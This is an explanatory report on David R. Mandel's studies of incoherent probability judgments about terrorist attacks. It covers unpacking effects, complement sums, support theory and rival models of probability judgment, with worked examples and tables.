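# David R. Mandel on incoherent probability judgments about terrorist attacks

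## What coherence requires, and why descriptions change judgments

A subjective probability is how strongly a person believes something is or will be true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Psychologists study how well these numbers match events and whether they are consistent with one another, as the rules of probability require. In 2005 the Canadian psychologist David R. Mandel found that people's probability judgments about a terrorist attack do not obey these rules. According to his Policy Options contributor page, Mandel is a senior scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada in Toronto and an adjunct professor of psychology at York University.

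Mandel's list of *published articles* includes two papers on the subject. *Are risk assessments of a terrorist attack coherent?* appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* in 2005, and The Washington Post featured it in September 2007. In *Violations of coherence in subjective probability*, published in *Cognition* in 2008, he proposed an explanation for such violations. Both papers assume some probability theory and a psychological theory called support theory.

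### Coherence and accuracy

A set of probability judgments is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. In *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015) present coherence as an extension of logical consistency from beliefs that are simply true or false to beliefs held with some degree of confidence. Consistency allows any beliefs that can all be true together, and coherence similarly leaves some freedom in choosing probabilities. For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two statements can give any probability from 0.2 to 0.6 to the claim that both are true and remain coherent.

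Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, which is agreement with the world. A forecaster who puts 0.99 on a major attack this year and 0.01 on no such attack is coherent, but badly wrong if years like this one nearly always pass without a major attack. A forecaster whose probabilities are incoherent may well be closer to the truth. But incoherent probabilities cannot all be right, because no possible set of true probabilities contains them. An outsider can therefore find the error without knowing anything about terrorism or waiting to see what happens.

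This is an advantage for terrorism forecasts, which are hard to check against outcomes. Neither an attack nor a year without one can show whether a forecast of 0.10 was right. Scoring such forecasts requires collecting many of them and counting how often the events occurred, and large attacks are too rare for that. The difficulty is greatest for nuclear terrorism, where Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point to the lack of a detailed historical record and describe numerical models whose estimates vary wildly. People's memories of their earlier expectations are a poor substitute for records. In *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005) analysed surveys in which more than half of the respondents, looking back from 2002, 2003 or 2004, reported that their assessment of future risk had not risen after September 11. Viscusi and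 Zeckhauser judged this to be a bias of recollection, partly because government spending and insurance markets suggested that assessments of risk had risen.

### Two rules and a sure loss

Additivity is the rule that the probability of an event equals the sum of the probabilities of the non-overlapping parts that make it up. If A and B cannot both happen, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The complement rule concerns an event and its negation, such as "an attack" and "no attack", which are known as binary complements:

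P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

The complement rule follows from additivity because A and not-A cannot both happen, one of them must, and a certainty has probability 1. By the same reasoning, probabilities must sum to 1 across any set of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) call this requirement "unitarity" in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

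Consider an invented forecaster who answers three questions about the coming year:

- P(any terrorist attack) = 0.10
- P(attack by Al Qaeda) = 0.14
- P(attack by others) = 0.10

The last two events are mutually exclusive if, for instance, all three questions refer to the first attack of the year. Additivity then requires the first answer to equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.24. "Any terrorist attack" is a packed description because it names the event as a whole, while the other two descriptions unpack it into parts. Mandel and colleagues measure the discrepancy with the unpacking factor, which is the sum of the judgments of the parts divided by the judgment of the whole. Additivity requires a factor of 1, but here it is 0.24/0.10, or 2.4, which is also the mean factor that Mandel found in 2005.

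Overlap between the parts can explain some of the excess, but not all of it. Al Qaeda and another group could both attack in the same year, and adding the probabilities of the parts would count that possibility twice. But an attack by anyone is at least as probable as an attack by Al Qaeda, so the forecaster's first answer should still be at least 0.14. More generally, when one person's judgments of two parts add up to more than twice their judgment of the whole (a factor above 2), that person must have judged at least one part likelier than the whole, which is incoherent however much the parts overlap.

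Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly make this cruder error, judging "A or B" less likely than A alone or B alone. They ruled out the possibility that people were reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". The errors looked more like averaging, as if people judged the likelihood of "A or B" to lie somewhere between those of A and B. If people averaged two parts exactly, the unpacking factor would be 2.

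The usual argument that incoherence is a defect, and not just a departure from a textbook, is about money. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability 0.14, then 14 cents is by that forecaster's lights a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. So the invented forecaster should be willing to buy a ticket on an Al Qaeda attack for 14 cents, buy one on an attack by others for 10 cents, and sell one on any attack for 10 cents. These trades cost 24 cents and bring in 10, which leaves the forecaster 14 cents down before anything has happened. With the parts exclusive, nothing that happens afterwards can recover the money:

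| What happens | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | $0 | $0 | 14 cents lost |
| Attack by Al Qaeda | $1 | $1 | 14 cents lost |
| Attack by others | $1 | $1 | 14 cents lost |

The two tickets on the parts are together worth exactly as much as the ticket on the whole, so the forecaster has put two different prices on the same thing. Even if the parts are not mutually exclusive, the forecaster is sure to lose money by buying the Al Qaeda ticket for 14 cents and selling the ticket on any attack for 10. The loss is 4 cents, or $1.04 if only some other group attacks.

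Philosophers and statisticians call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Cruz and colleagues cite the theorem about such bets as the justification for the rules of probability. The argument does not depend on anyone gambling, and it does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. The forecaster could restore coherence by raising the probability of the whole to 0.24, lowering the probabilities of the parts until they sum to 0.10, or adjusting both to meet in between.

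### Support theory

In standard probability theory, probabilities attach to events, so two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave the best-known explanation of why people break this rule. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so different descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgments.

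Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set the theory out in two formulas. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for A that the person has available. The evidence may be hard data, such as the homicide rate in a population. It may also be an impression, such as how closely a student called Jim resembles the stereotype of an engineer. When people judge how probable A is as against a rival B, they weigh one support against the other:

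P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The second formula compares descriptions of the same event:

s(whole) ≤ s(part 1 or part 2) ≤ s(part 1) + s(part 2).

"Homicide" is a whole in this sense, and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" describes the same deaths by listing the parts. Brenner and Koehler call the first kind of description an implicit disjunction and the second an explicit one. According to the formula, the list has at least as much support as the single word, and the parts have at least as much support as the list when people assess each part separately and add the results.

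Koehler and colleagues suggest two reasons why naming the parts adds support. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may give more prominence to possibilities they had in mind but were neglecting. In either case, people seem to judge the whole by forming a summary impression of it rather than by adding up its parts.

Ratings that Koehler and colleagues collected from 46 Stanford students give a hint of how that impression forms. The students rated how closely four university courses were related to each of four social sciences, and to the social sciences as a whole. Every course was rated somewhat lower for the whole than for the best-matching single discipline. French literature, for example, scored 3.50 out of 10 for sociology and 3.36 for social science in general. Koehler and colleagues suggest that students asked about the whole may have thought of the part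 that fitted best. If people do the same with probabilities, the less obvious parts contribute little to their judgment of the whole.

The theory first predicts that the judged probabilities of an event's parts will sum to more than the judged probability of the whole. W stands for "a terrorist attack", A for "an attack by Al Qaeda", B for "an attack by others" and N for "no attack", and S is s(A) + s(B) + s(N).

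1. People judge W against N. Since s(W) is at most s(A) + s(B), the judged probability of W is at most (s(A) + s(B)) / S.
2. People judge A against "no attack by Al Qaeda". That rival is itself a packed description, covering both B and N, so its support is at most s(B) + s(N). The judged probability of A is therefore at least s(A) / S. By the same reasoning, that of B is at least s(B) / S.
3. Adding the two parts gives at least (s(A) + s(B)) / S, which is as much as the whole can reach, or more.

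Packing thus works twice in the same direction. It weakens the whole when people judge the whole, and it weakens the rival when they judge a part. Some invented support values reproduce the invented forecaster's answers:

| Description | Its support | Support of its rival | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist attack | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |
| An attack by Al Qaeda or by others | 18 | 90 | 0.17 |
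| An attack by Al Qaeda | 15 | 90 | 0.14 |
| An attack by others | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |

"No attack by Al Qaeda" has a support of only 90 because it makes the forecaster think of a year without any attack, but not of an attack by somebody else. If the forecaster had fully counted that possibility, its support would have been 100. The formulas also allow "a terrorist attack" to have less support than "an attack by Al Qaeda", so the theory allows factors above 2 as well as moderate ones.

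There was already substantial evidence for this prediction by 1997. In their first experiment, Koehler and colleagues described students who each majored in one of four social sciences and had taken a particular course, and asked 115 people for the probability of each major. The four answers for any one course should sum to 1, but only 7 of the 115 people had totals of 1 or less. The four questions about a course named different students, so the total is not strictly one person's view of one case, but a first name and an initial are little help in judging a student's major. Earlier studies had also found totals above 1 among physicians and options traders.

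The experiment also showed that the excess grows when the evidence fits every candidate. Statistics and Western civilization, which fit most social sciences, produced higher totals than physics and French literature. Evidence that raises the probability of one major must lower the combined probability of the others, but it can increase the support for all four at once. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the totals are larger because people unpack the rival less thoroughly when the description in front of them already has strong support. The same idea implies that a vague warning about terrorism, equally compatible with every group, would raise the judged probability of each group and make the judgments less coherent.

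The second prediction is that binary complements will sum to 1. When people judge "an attack" against "no attack", and then "no attack" against "an attack", the two supports simply change places:

s(W) / (s(W) + s(N)) + s(N) / (s(W) + s(N)) = 1.

The result depends only on the first formula, and it holds for any support values as long as they stay the same from one question to the next. Mandel and others have found in some experiments that the probabilities of complements don't sum to 1. This is evidence against the first formula, but the claim that naming parts adds support could still be true.

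Even when people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses sum to 1, that is limited evidence of coherence. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, argues that a numerical scale itself encourages such sums. Asking for a number out of 100 in effect asks people to divide 100 points between two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for it. Koehler and colleagues gave more explicit instructions, stating that a 35% chance of one major meant a 65% chance of some other. The totals across four majors still exceeded 1, so a reminder about complements does not make longer lists coherent.

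### Two meanings of "subadditive"

Much of this literature describes its findings as "subadditive", but the word can refer to opposite results. In its mathematical sense, it means that a whole receives less than the sum of its parts. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) follow that sense in *Medicine in words and numbers*, a study of Dutch general practitioners, where they use "subadditivity" to mean that the probabilities of all the possible diagnoses add up to more than 100%. Koehler and colleagues likewise use "superadditive" for totals below 1. For binary complements, however, some authors use "subadditive" when the sum falls short of 1, so "sub" describes the sum of the parts rather than the whole.

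From here on, "subadditive" means only that people judge a whole less likely than the sum of its parts. When the probabilities people give for an attack and for no attack don't add up to 1, this report uses "sum below 1" or "sum above 1" instead.

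## The 2005 experiments on unpacking a terrorist attack

In two experiments for his 2005 paper, Mandel asked undergraduates to forecast terrorism. One forecast covered terrorism as a whole, and the others separated acts by Al Qaeda from acts by operatives unaffiliated with it. According to Mandel and colleagues, the mean unpacking factor of 2.4 comes from these experiments.

The two parts seem to cover every case, since any operative either is or is not affiliated with Al Qaeda. If they did omit something, the students' estimates would be even harder to defend. For example, if some students did not count a lone attacker as an "operative", their two estimates should have added up to less than their estimate for terrorism as a whole.

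With only two parts, a factor of 2.4 means that at least one of them came out, on average, at least 20% likelier than the broader event that contains it. This is an error of the kind that Carlson and Yates found with "A or B", and it is larger than several simple habits of answering would produce:

- A student who gave the same number to every question would have a factor of exactly 2.
- A student who heard "terrorism" and thought only of the likeliest perpetrator would give the whole the same probability as the larger part, for a factor of at most 2.
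- A student who disliked extreme numbers, and moved every estimate halfway towards 50%, would turn coherent beliefs of 10%, 7% and 3% into answers of 30%, 28.5% and 26.5%. The factor would be 1.83.

None of these habits would lead people to judge the whole less likely than its larger part. The figure of 2.4 is possible only if the word "terrorism" brings less to mind than a description of one kind of terrorism does.

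### Overlap between the parts

One defence of the students is that both kinds of attack could happen in the same period. Someone who expects a violent year might coherently put 60% on an attack by Al Qaeda, 60% on an attack by others and 80% on an attack by anyone. The parts then sum to 120%, and the factor is 1.5.

How far can this defence go? The calculation that follows is ordinary probability theory and not one of Mandel's findings. Let A be an attack by Al Qaeda and B an attack by others. For any two events,

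P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Dividing both sides by P(A or B), the probability of the whole, gives the factor that a coherent person should have:

factor = 1 + P(A and B) / P(A or B).

The fraction on the right is the probability that both kinds of attack occur, given that at least one does. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed 2; a factor of 2.4 would require a probability of 1.4.

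The limit of 2 is also very generous. It applies only to someone who is certain that an attack by either kind of perpetrator would come with an attack by the other. If the two kinds of attack are independent and equally likely, the coherent factor is much lower unless attacks are close to certain:

| Probability of each kind of attack | Probability of at least one | Sum of the parts | Coherent factor |
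|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 10% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 36% | 40% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 99% | 180% | 1.82 |

The two kinds of attack may not be independent. A war could provoke both, or one attack could inspire another, and either would raise the coherent factor. A longer period would also raise it, because there would be more time for both to happen. Overlap could therefore explain a good part, though not all, of the excess over 1 if the students thought attacks very likely, and almost none of it if they thought attacks rare.

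Other studies have avoided the problem by using parts that cannot overlap. Witteman and colleagues gave Dutch general practitioners three written cases, each with a list of mutually exclusive diagnoses that together covered every possibility. The short list had two named diagnoses and "other", and the long list split "other" into several diagnoses. In all three cases, the doctors' probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the total was significantly higher with the long list. An unpacking effect can therefore occur without overlap, although we cannot infer from this how much overlap contributed to Mandel's.

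### Two ways to reach a mean of 2.4

The limit of 2 applies to one coherent person, whereas 2.4 is an average. Mandel and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence, without specifying how the average was calculated or whether the same students judged the whole and the parts. Both details affect what can be concluded from the result.

The first possibility is that every student answered all the questions and 2.4 is the mean of their individual factors. In that case at least one student was incoherent, because coherent answers can't produce a factor above 2, but there may have been only one. For example, nine of ten students could have a factor of 1 while the tenth puts terrorism at 1%, an attack by Al Qaeda at 10% and an attack by others at 5%, which is a factor of 15. The mean for the ten would be 2.4. Individual ratios are volatile when the estimate of the whole is small, so a few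 careless answers near zero can dominate the mean.

A ratio of means, which divides the sum of the average estimates for the two parts by the average estimate for the whole, is harder to distort in this way. If the nine coherent students in the example all put terrorism at 20%, the group's ratio of means is only about 1.08. A ratio of means of 2.4 would require either many students whose estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole, or a few students for whom that excess is very large in percentage points. The limit of 2 still applies, because if every student rates neither part as more likely than the whole, the average for each part can't exceed the average for the whole.

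If different students judged the whole and the parts, there are no individual factors to average, so a ratio of group means is the natural measure. That ratio cannot show that any particular student was incoherent. Mandel (2014) notes in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, in another context, that people with the same information may hold different degrees of belief and can be equally good reasoners if each respects the requirements of coherence. One group of students could therefore think terrorism unlikely and another think it likely without either being incoherent.

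Random assignment deals with much of this difficulty, because two large groups formed by chance should hold nearly the same beliefs on average before they read their question. A factor well above 2 is then evidence that the wording changed the answers, if the excess is larger than chance differences between the groups would produce.

Because the comparison is between groups, overlap between the two kinds of attack can still be part of the explanation. If reading about Al Qaeda raised a group's belief in an attack of any kind by a fifth, and the group also thought that the two kinds of attack always came together, the factor would be 1.2 × 2, or 2.4, even if every student were coherent. But total overlap is hardly credible. If the two kinds of attack were independent and each had a 20% probability, the wording would have to more than double the group's belief in an attack to produce the same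 factor. The defence of the students therefore rests mostly on the effect of the name "Al Qaeda" on them.

### Naming Al Qaeda

Someone who had never heard of Al Qaeda would learn from Mandel's question that the group existed and that a researcher took it seriously as a threat. That person could reasonably raise their estimate of the probability of an attack. Mandel describes a person's prior probability as conditional on everything the person knows before new evidence arrives, and he distinguishes static requirements of coherence from dynamic ones, which govern the revision of beliefs. Estimates made before and after reading the question would be based on different knowledge, so additivity does not require them to agree.

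The name "Al Qaeda" probably reminded the students of something they already knew rather than telling them much that was new. Few undergraduates between September 2001 and the paper's publication can have been unaware of the group.

Reminders can strongly affect judgments of frequency and probability. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a paper that explains probability judgments by the examples people draw from memory or imagination, describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many words in four pages of a novel would fit a pattern. The pattern either ended in "ing" or was the same length with "n" as the second-to-last letter. Participants gave higher estimates for "ing" and found such words easier to think of, even though every word that fits the "ing" pattern also fits the other one. The narrower description was a better cue for searching memory.

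"Al Qaeda" may work in the same way. "Terrorism" is a vague cue, whereas the name of a group brings to mind particular attacks, people and threats. This would explain how people could judge a part to be more probable than the whole, as a factor of 2.4 requires. The same mechanism is one of support theory's two explanations for the unpacking effect, so it supports the usual interpretation of Mandel's result.

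The reminder is weaker as an excuse for incoherent judgments. If a student remembers something that makes an attack by Al Qaeda seem more likely, the student should judge an attack by anyone to be at least as likely. A student who has already put the probability of an attack by anyone at 10%, and then puts that of an attack by Al Qaeda at 14%, has a reason to go back and raise the first answer. A student who judged the specific kinds of attack first has no excuse, because the reminder came before the question about any attack. Only students who never saw the other version of the question are blameless, because they had no earlier or later answer to reconcile with their own.

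Even then, the inconsistency remains a problem for whoever uses the forecasts. An agency that asks one team about "terrorism" and another about Al Qaeda and everyone else would receive two incompatible estimates of the same threat. Its estimate would depend on how the question was phrased, even if every forecaster answered sensibly. The category of unaffiliated operatives also covers many possibilities, from rival organisations to individuals acting alone. Splitting it would probably have raised the total further, as splitting "other" did with the doctors.

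Mentioning the parts of a risk can also make it seem smaller. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe 13 experiments in which Karmarkar and Kupor found this effect. In one example, people learn that a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection. Some also learn that 10% of people get the infection from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. Those who see the additional figures think infection is less likely.

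Mandel's students had to estimate a probability for each kind of attack, which meant searching for reasons why it might happen, whereas people in the flea example are given the probabilities, each of which is small compared with the total. Unpacking seems to raise estimates because people find evidence when they consider each part, not simply because the part is mentioned. A briefing that listed a small probability for every terrorist group might even make readers less worried about terrorism overall, although these experiments did not test that.

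### Student participants

The participants were undergraduates, who probably knew little about the groups involved and may have given the questions only a few seconds' thought. A specialist would already have Al Qaeda in mind on reading "a terrorist attack", so naming the group should raise a specialist's estimate less than a student's.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the figure of 2.4 to professionals, but it is a weaker argument against the effect itself. The students needed no special knowledge to see that an attack by Al Qaeda is a terrorist attack, so ignorance of terrorism does not explain why they failed to use that fact. The doctors studied by Witteman and colleagues were judging diagnoses, which is their own field, and their totals still exceeded 100%, whether they answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined the two.

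Doctors are still an imperfect stand-in for terrorism analysts. They see many patients and often find out what was wrong with them, while a terrorism analyst may wait years for a single relevant event. Less feedback could make the analyst's judgments worse, but an analyst may also have more practice at setting out alternative hypotheses. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues wrote that no research had yet examined whether intelligence analysts are susceptible to the unpacking effect, which their own experiment then tested.

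### Which estimate was nearer the truth

The unpacking factor is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack really was. Estimates of 2% for the whole and 4.8% for the sum of the parts give a factor of 2.4, and so do estimates of 30% and 72%.

Either the estimate for the whole or the sum of the parts could be more accurate. If people overlook real dangers when they think about "terrorism", their estimate for the whole is too low and the parts correct it. But people may also assign too much probability to vivid groups, and summing the parts then adds up those exaggerations. If the estimate for the whole is 10% and the parts sum to 24%, the sum is closer to the true probability only if that probability was above 17%.

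Even that comparison treats the sum as a forecast of an attack by anyone, which is correct only if the parts cannot overlap. If they can, estimates of 14% for Al Qaeda and 10% for others are compatible with any estimate from 14% to 24% for an attack by anyone. Past attacks offer some guidance about whether the estimate for the whole is too low or the estimates for the parts are too high, but someone must first decide whether to count attacks in one country or many, since 2001 or over several decades, and all attacks or only the deadliest. Mandel makes the same point about a woman with a positive mammogram, who must choose among imperfect groups of past patients to compare herself with because no single group is ideal.

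## Judging an attack and no attack: the 2008 account and its rivals

An attack and no attack cannot both happen in the same place and period, so overlap cannot justify breaking the complement rule, though it does complicate comparisons between an attack and its parts. Averages are also easier to interpret here than in the unpacking experiments. If each person's two answers sum to 1, the average sum is also 1. The two average answers should still sum to about 1 even if large, randomly assigned groups each answer only one of the questions.

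### Sums below 1

The 2005 paper covered these questions too. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) lists it with six other papers in which people's probabilities for binary complements summed to less than 1, which he describes as the result of most studies. He also names three exceptions, one co-written by Tversky, and refers readers to his 2005 paper for an explanation of why the studies differ.

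If someone puts 30% on an attack and 60% on no attack, the two probabilities add up to 90%. By the betting argument, this person should be willing to sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is an attack and, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. One of the tickets must pay out, so the seller takes in 90 cents and pays out $1.

It is hard to find a simple explanation for both this result and the unpacking effect. If people overstated every probability, the parts of an attack would sum to more than the whole, but an attack and no attack would also sum to more than 1. If they understated every probability by the same proportion, an attack and no attack would sum to less than 1, but the unpacking factor would not change. An explanation of both findings has to account for why the parts of an attack sum to more than the whole while an attack and no attack sum to less than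 1.

### How the questions are laid out

People's answers to the two questions sum to 1 less often when unrelated items or tasks come between them. Mandel cites his 2005 paper and a 2013 paper he wrote with Karvetski and others for this finding. The likely reason is that someone who has just written 30% for an attack can see that 70% is left for no attack, but after ten minutes they have to judge the second question afresh.

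Question layout could therefore make studies disagree even if their participants were exactly alike. A sum of 1 is also weaker evidence when the questions are adjacent, because a person may have subtracted the first answer from 1 to get the second. That would show that they know the rule, but very little about how likely they would otherwise have thought the second event.

The spacing effect does not by itself explain why the average sum is below 1. If people forgot their first answer and their opinions merely wavered, some sums would be above 1 and others below, and the average would stay at 1. A full account therefore has to explain both why separated answers stop adding up to 1 and why their sums are too low on average.

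In the 2013 paper, many judgments of complements summed to 1 only because people had answered 50% to both questions. Mandel interprets such answers as a way of saying "I don't know" on questionnaires, which seldom offer that choice. When he offered it in Experiment 1b of the 2005 paper, 50% answers became much rarer.

A person who answers 50% to every question satisfies the complement rule but has an unpacking factor of 2, so passing one test of coherence doesn't guarantee passing another. Researchers who count sums of 1 without checking for pairs of 50% answers will overstate how many people reason about the two events together.

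In the first experiment of *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Windschitl had people express their certainty in words instead of numbers. Their answers showed that feeling more certain of one possibility did not always go with feeling less certain of the other. If that holds for terrorism, people could feel quite unsure that there will be an attack and also quite unsure that there won't. A sum below 1 may reflect that feeling when the layout of the questions does not prompt people to correct the total.

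### Representing a question and assessing it

Mandel's 2008 paper, *Violations of coherence in subjective probability*, attributes incoherence to two kinds of process. The first is representation, in which the question leads a person to think of the event and its alternative in a particular way. The second is assessment, in which the person turns that representation into a number.

A question about the probability of an attack might lead someone to picture a plot that succeeds and weigh it against plots that the police stop. A question about the probability of no attack might lead the same person to picture a year with no plots. Even if the person assesses both carefully, the two numbers may not sum to 1, because they are based on different sets of possibilities.

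Support theory requires the probabilities people give for an attack and for no attack to sum to 1. In Experiments 5 and 6 of the 2008 paper, the sums fell below 1, which counts against the theory's first formula but not its second.

The idea of two representations also fits the effect of spacing. A person who answers both questions together can use the same representation for both, while a person who answers them far apart has to build a new one for the second. But mismatched representations could make the sum too high or too low, so they don't explain why it is usually too low. One possible explanation comes from problems in which researchers can calculate the correct answer.

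Mandel gave eight such problems to 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence. The results here are from before he taught them a method for solving these problems and tested them again. The trainees imagined a game show on which they met a series of mystery people, each from one of two equally large groups, A and B. For each person, they learned whether the person had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common the attribute was in each group. They then estimated the probability that the person belonged to A and, immediately afterwards, the probability that the person belonged to B.

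People often confuse two probabilities in problems of this kind. The probability that a smoker belongs to Group A is not the probability that a member of Group A smokes. Researchers call the confusion the inverse fallacy, and it leads to sums that anyone can work out in advance:

| How common the observed result is in A and in B | Correct answers for A and B | Sum if a person gives the first pair of figures as the answers |
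|---|---|---|
| 42% and 2% | 95% and 5% | 0.44 |
| 60% and 20% | 75% and 25% | 0.80 |
| 80% and 40% | 67% and 33% | 1.20 |
| 98% and 58% | 63% and 37% | 1.56 |

In the 2008 account's terms, this looks like a failure of representation, because the person accurately copies a number that answers a different question.

The trainees' sums averaged 0.83 on the problems in the first two rows, where the fallacy predicts sums below 1, and 0.99 on those in the last two rows, where it predicts sums above 1. The two sets therefore differed in the predicted direction, but the second average did not exceed 1. In 2002, Villejoubert and Mandel had found sums both below and above 1, as predicted, on problems with the same figures.

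The fallacy cannot fully explain the results, though. The four sums in the right-hand column average exactly 1, so a group influenced only by the fallacy would show no overall shortfall. But the trainees' overall average was 0.91, with a standard error of 0.028, and Mandel calculates an average of 0.916 for the 2002 study, so something else lowered the sums in both studies.

The average of 0.91 also doesn't describe the typical trainee well. Excluding three who had mostly answered 50% to both questions, 54% of the trainees gave answers that added up to 1 on all eight problems. The others must have averaged about 0.8. Mandel thinks so many trainees were consistent because the two questions came one after the other. Whatever lowers the sums seems to affect some people strongly and others not at all, at least when it is easy to notice that the two answers should add up to 1.

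Applying the fallacy to terrorism takes some speculation, because the undergraduates of 2005 had no table of diagnostic percentages. An analyst might have something close to one. Suppose a certain kind of intercepted message turns up before 42% of attacks and in 2% of periods without an attack, and one period in ten has an attack. When the message appears, the correct probabilities are 70% for an attack and 30% for none. An analyst who commits the fallacy says 42% and 2%. Students with only the news may do something looser but similar, asking how well the news fits an attack and then how well it fits a year without one. If it fits neither well, both probability judgments will be low.

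### Little evidence for either side

That last possibility is close to the explanation that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz proposed in 1999. They expect the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses to sum to less than 1 when little evidence comes to mind for either. A person who finds few reasons to expect an attack gives it a low probability, then does the same for no attack after finding few reasons to be confident of that. The mistake is to give one side a low probability because the evidence for it is weak, without noticing that the evidence for the other side is just as weak.

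Support theory excludes this because it only compares the two supports. Supports of 1 and 9 give the same probabilities as supports of 100 and 900. A small change to its first formula lets the amount of evidence matter. Let u be a fixed quantity that stands for what the person feels they don't know, and divide by it as well:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + u).

The two complements then sum to (s(A) + s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B) + u), which is always below 1 and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The formula only illustrates the idea, but it shows that the complement result and the unpacking effect can occur together. The invented forecaster from the discussion of support theory had support values of 10 for an attack, 90 for no attack, 15 for an attack by Al Qaeda and 10 for an attack by others, with a rival of 90 for each part. If u is 10, the forecaster now gives 9% to an attack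 and 82% to no attack, a sum of 0.91. The forecaster gives 13% and 9% to the two parts, and the unpacking factor is still 2.4.

The trainees' results allow a rough check of the formula. If the percentages in the game-show problems serve as the supports, the problems in the first two rows of the table are the ones with little evidence for either group, and they are also the ones on which the sums fell short of 1. Choosing u so that the formula gives 0.83 for these problems makes it predict 0.92 for the others. The trainees' average on the others was 0.99, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.07, so the prediction is not badly wrong. The 2002 results are harder to explain, because no positive value of u can produce a sum above 1.

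Ignorance doesn't always lead to low numbers, either. People who answer 50% to both questions presumably have little evidence for either side, yet their answers sum to 1. Some people who lack evidence may answer this way while others give both possibilities low probabilities. If so, a "don't know" option could lower the average sum among those who still give numbers, because some people who would have answered 50% would choose it instead. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz's idea also implies that specialists in terrorism should come closer to 1 than undergraduates when both groups answer the two questions far apart, since specialists have more evidence for both an attack and a year without one.

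### Errors in reading memory

Costello and Watts explain incoherence very differently. In their model, probability theory plus noise, people reason correctly about probability but read their memories imperfectly.

Imagine that someone estimates the probability of an attack by going through remembered periods and counting those that contained one. The true share in memory is p. Each time the person checks a period, there is a probability d of misreading it, so that a period with an attack counts as one without, or the reverse. A period adds to the count in two ways: it contained an attack and the person read it correctly, or it did not and the person misread it. The average estimate is therefore

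p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Misreading pulls estimates towards 50%. It raises the estimate for a rare event, because there are many periods without an attack that can be misread as having one, and few periods with an attack that can be misread as having none. The imaginary student of the previous section who moved every estimate halfway towards 50% behaves like a person with d = 0.25.

For an attack and no attack, the errors cancel:

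(1 − 2d)p + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1.

They do not cancel for an attack and its parts. Let the parts be mutually exclusive, with shares a and b in memory, so that the whole has a share of a + b. The estimates for the parts sum on average to (1 − 2d)(a + b) + 2d, and the estimate for the whole averages (1 − 2d)(a + b) + d. The difference is d. Two estimates each pick up the error once, and the single estimate for the whole picks it up only once in all. With d at 5%, the figures might be:

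| Event | Share in memory | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | 10% | 14% |
| No attack | 90% | 86% |
| An attack by Al Qaeda | 6% | 10.4% |
| An attack by others | 4% | 8.6% |

The complements sum to 100%, while the parts sum to 19% against 14% for the whole.

The model therefore predicts an unpacking effect even if people have no bias towards vivid groups and forget nothing when they hear the word "terrorism". It also explains why longer lists give higher totals. For n hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 1 for a pair and rises by d with each added hypothesis. The Dutch doctors' totals rose in this way when Witteman and colleagues split "other" into several diagnoses.

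The model fits Mandel's results less well. It cannot produce an average sum below 1 for any value of d, so the complement findings of 2005 and 2008 contradict it. The trainees' 0.91 is weaker evidence against it, because they had the relevant figures in front of them and did not need to search their memories. The model can more easily explain the spacing effect, since two separate readings of memory would seldom give answers that add up to exactly 1, while a person who answers both questions together can subtract the first answer from 1.

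The model also doesn't easily produce a factor of 2.4. The average estimate rises with p, and a part can't have a larger share of memory than the whole, so neither part can average more than the whole. The average estimates for the two parts therefore add up to at most twice the average for the whole, even when the parts overlap. An average of individual factors could exceed 2, but if Mandel's figure is a ratio of averages, misreading at a single rate does not explain it.

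Koehler and colleagues' results for students are also difficult for Costello and Watts's model to explain. With four possible majors, the judged probabilities should total 1 + 2d whatever course the student had taken, but the totals were higher for courses that suited most of the majors. Costello and Watts could reply that d varies with the evidence, but their account of misreading does not explain why a course in statistics should make memory harder to read than a course in physics.

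*The Bayesian Sampler* derives the same average in a different way. In its model, people know that the few examples they have drawn are a poor guide, so they adjust their estimate towards 50%. Someone who draws eight periods, finds no attack in any of them, and adds one imaginary period with an attack and one without will answer 1 in 10 rather than zero. On average, this adjustment gives the same result as the noise formula with d = 0.1. The model therefore has the same limits, and the average judgments of complements still sum to 1 and neither part can average more than the whole.

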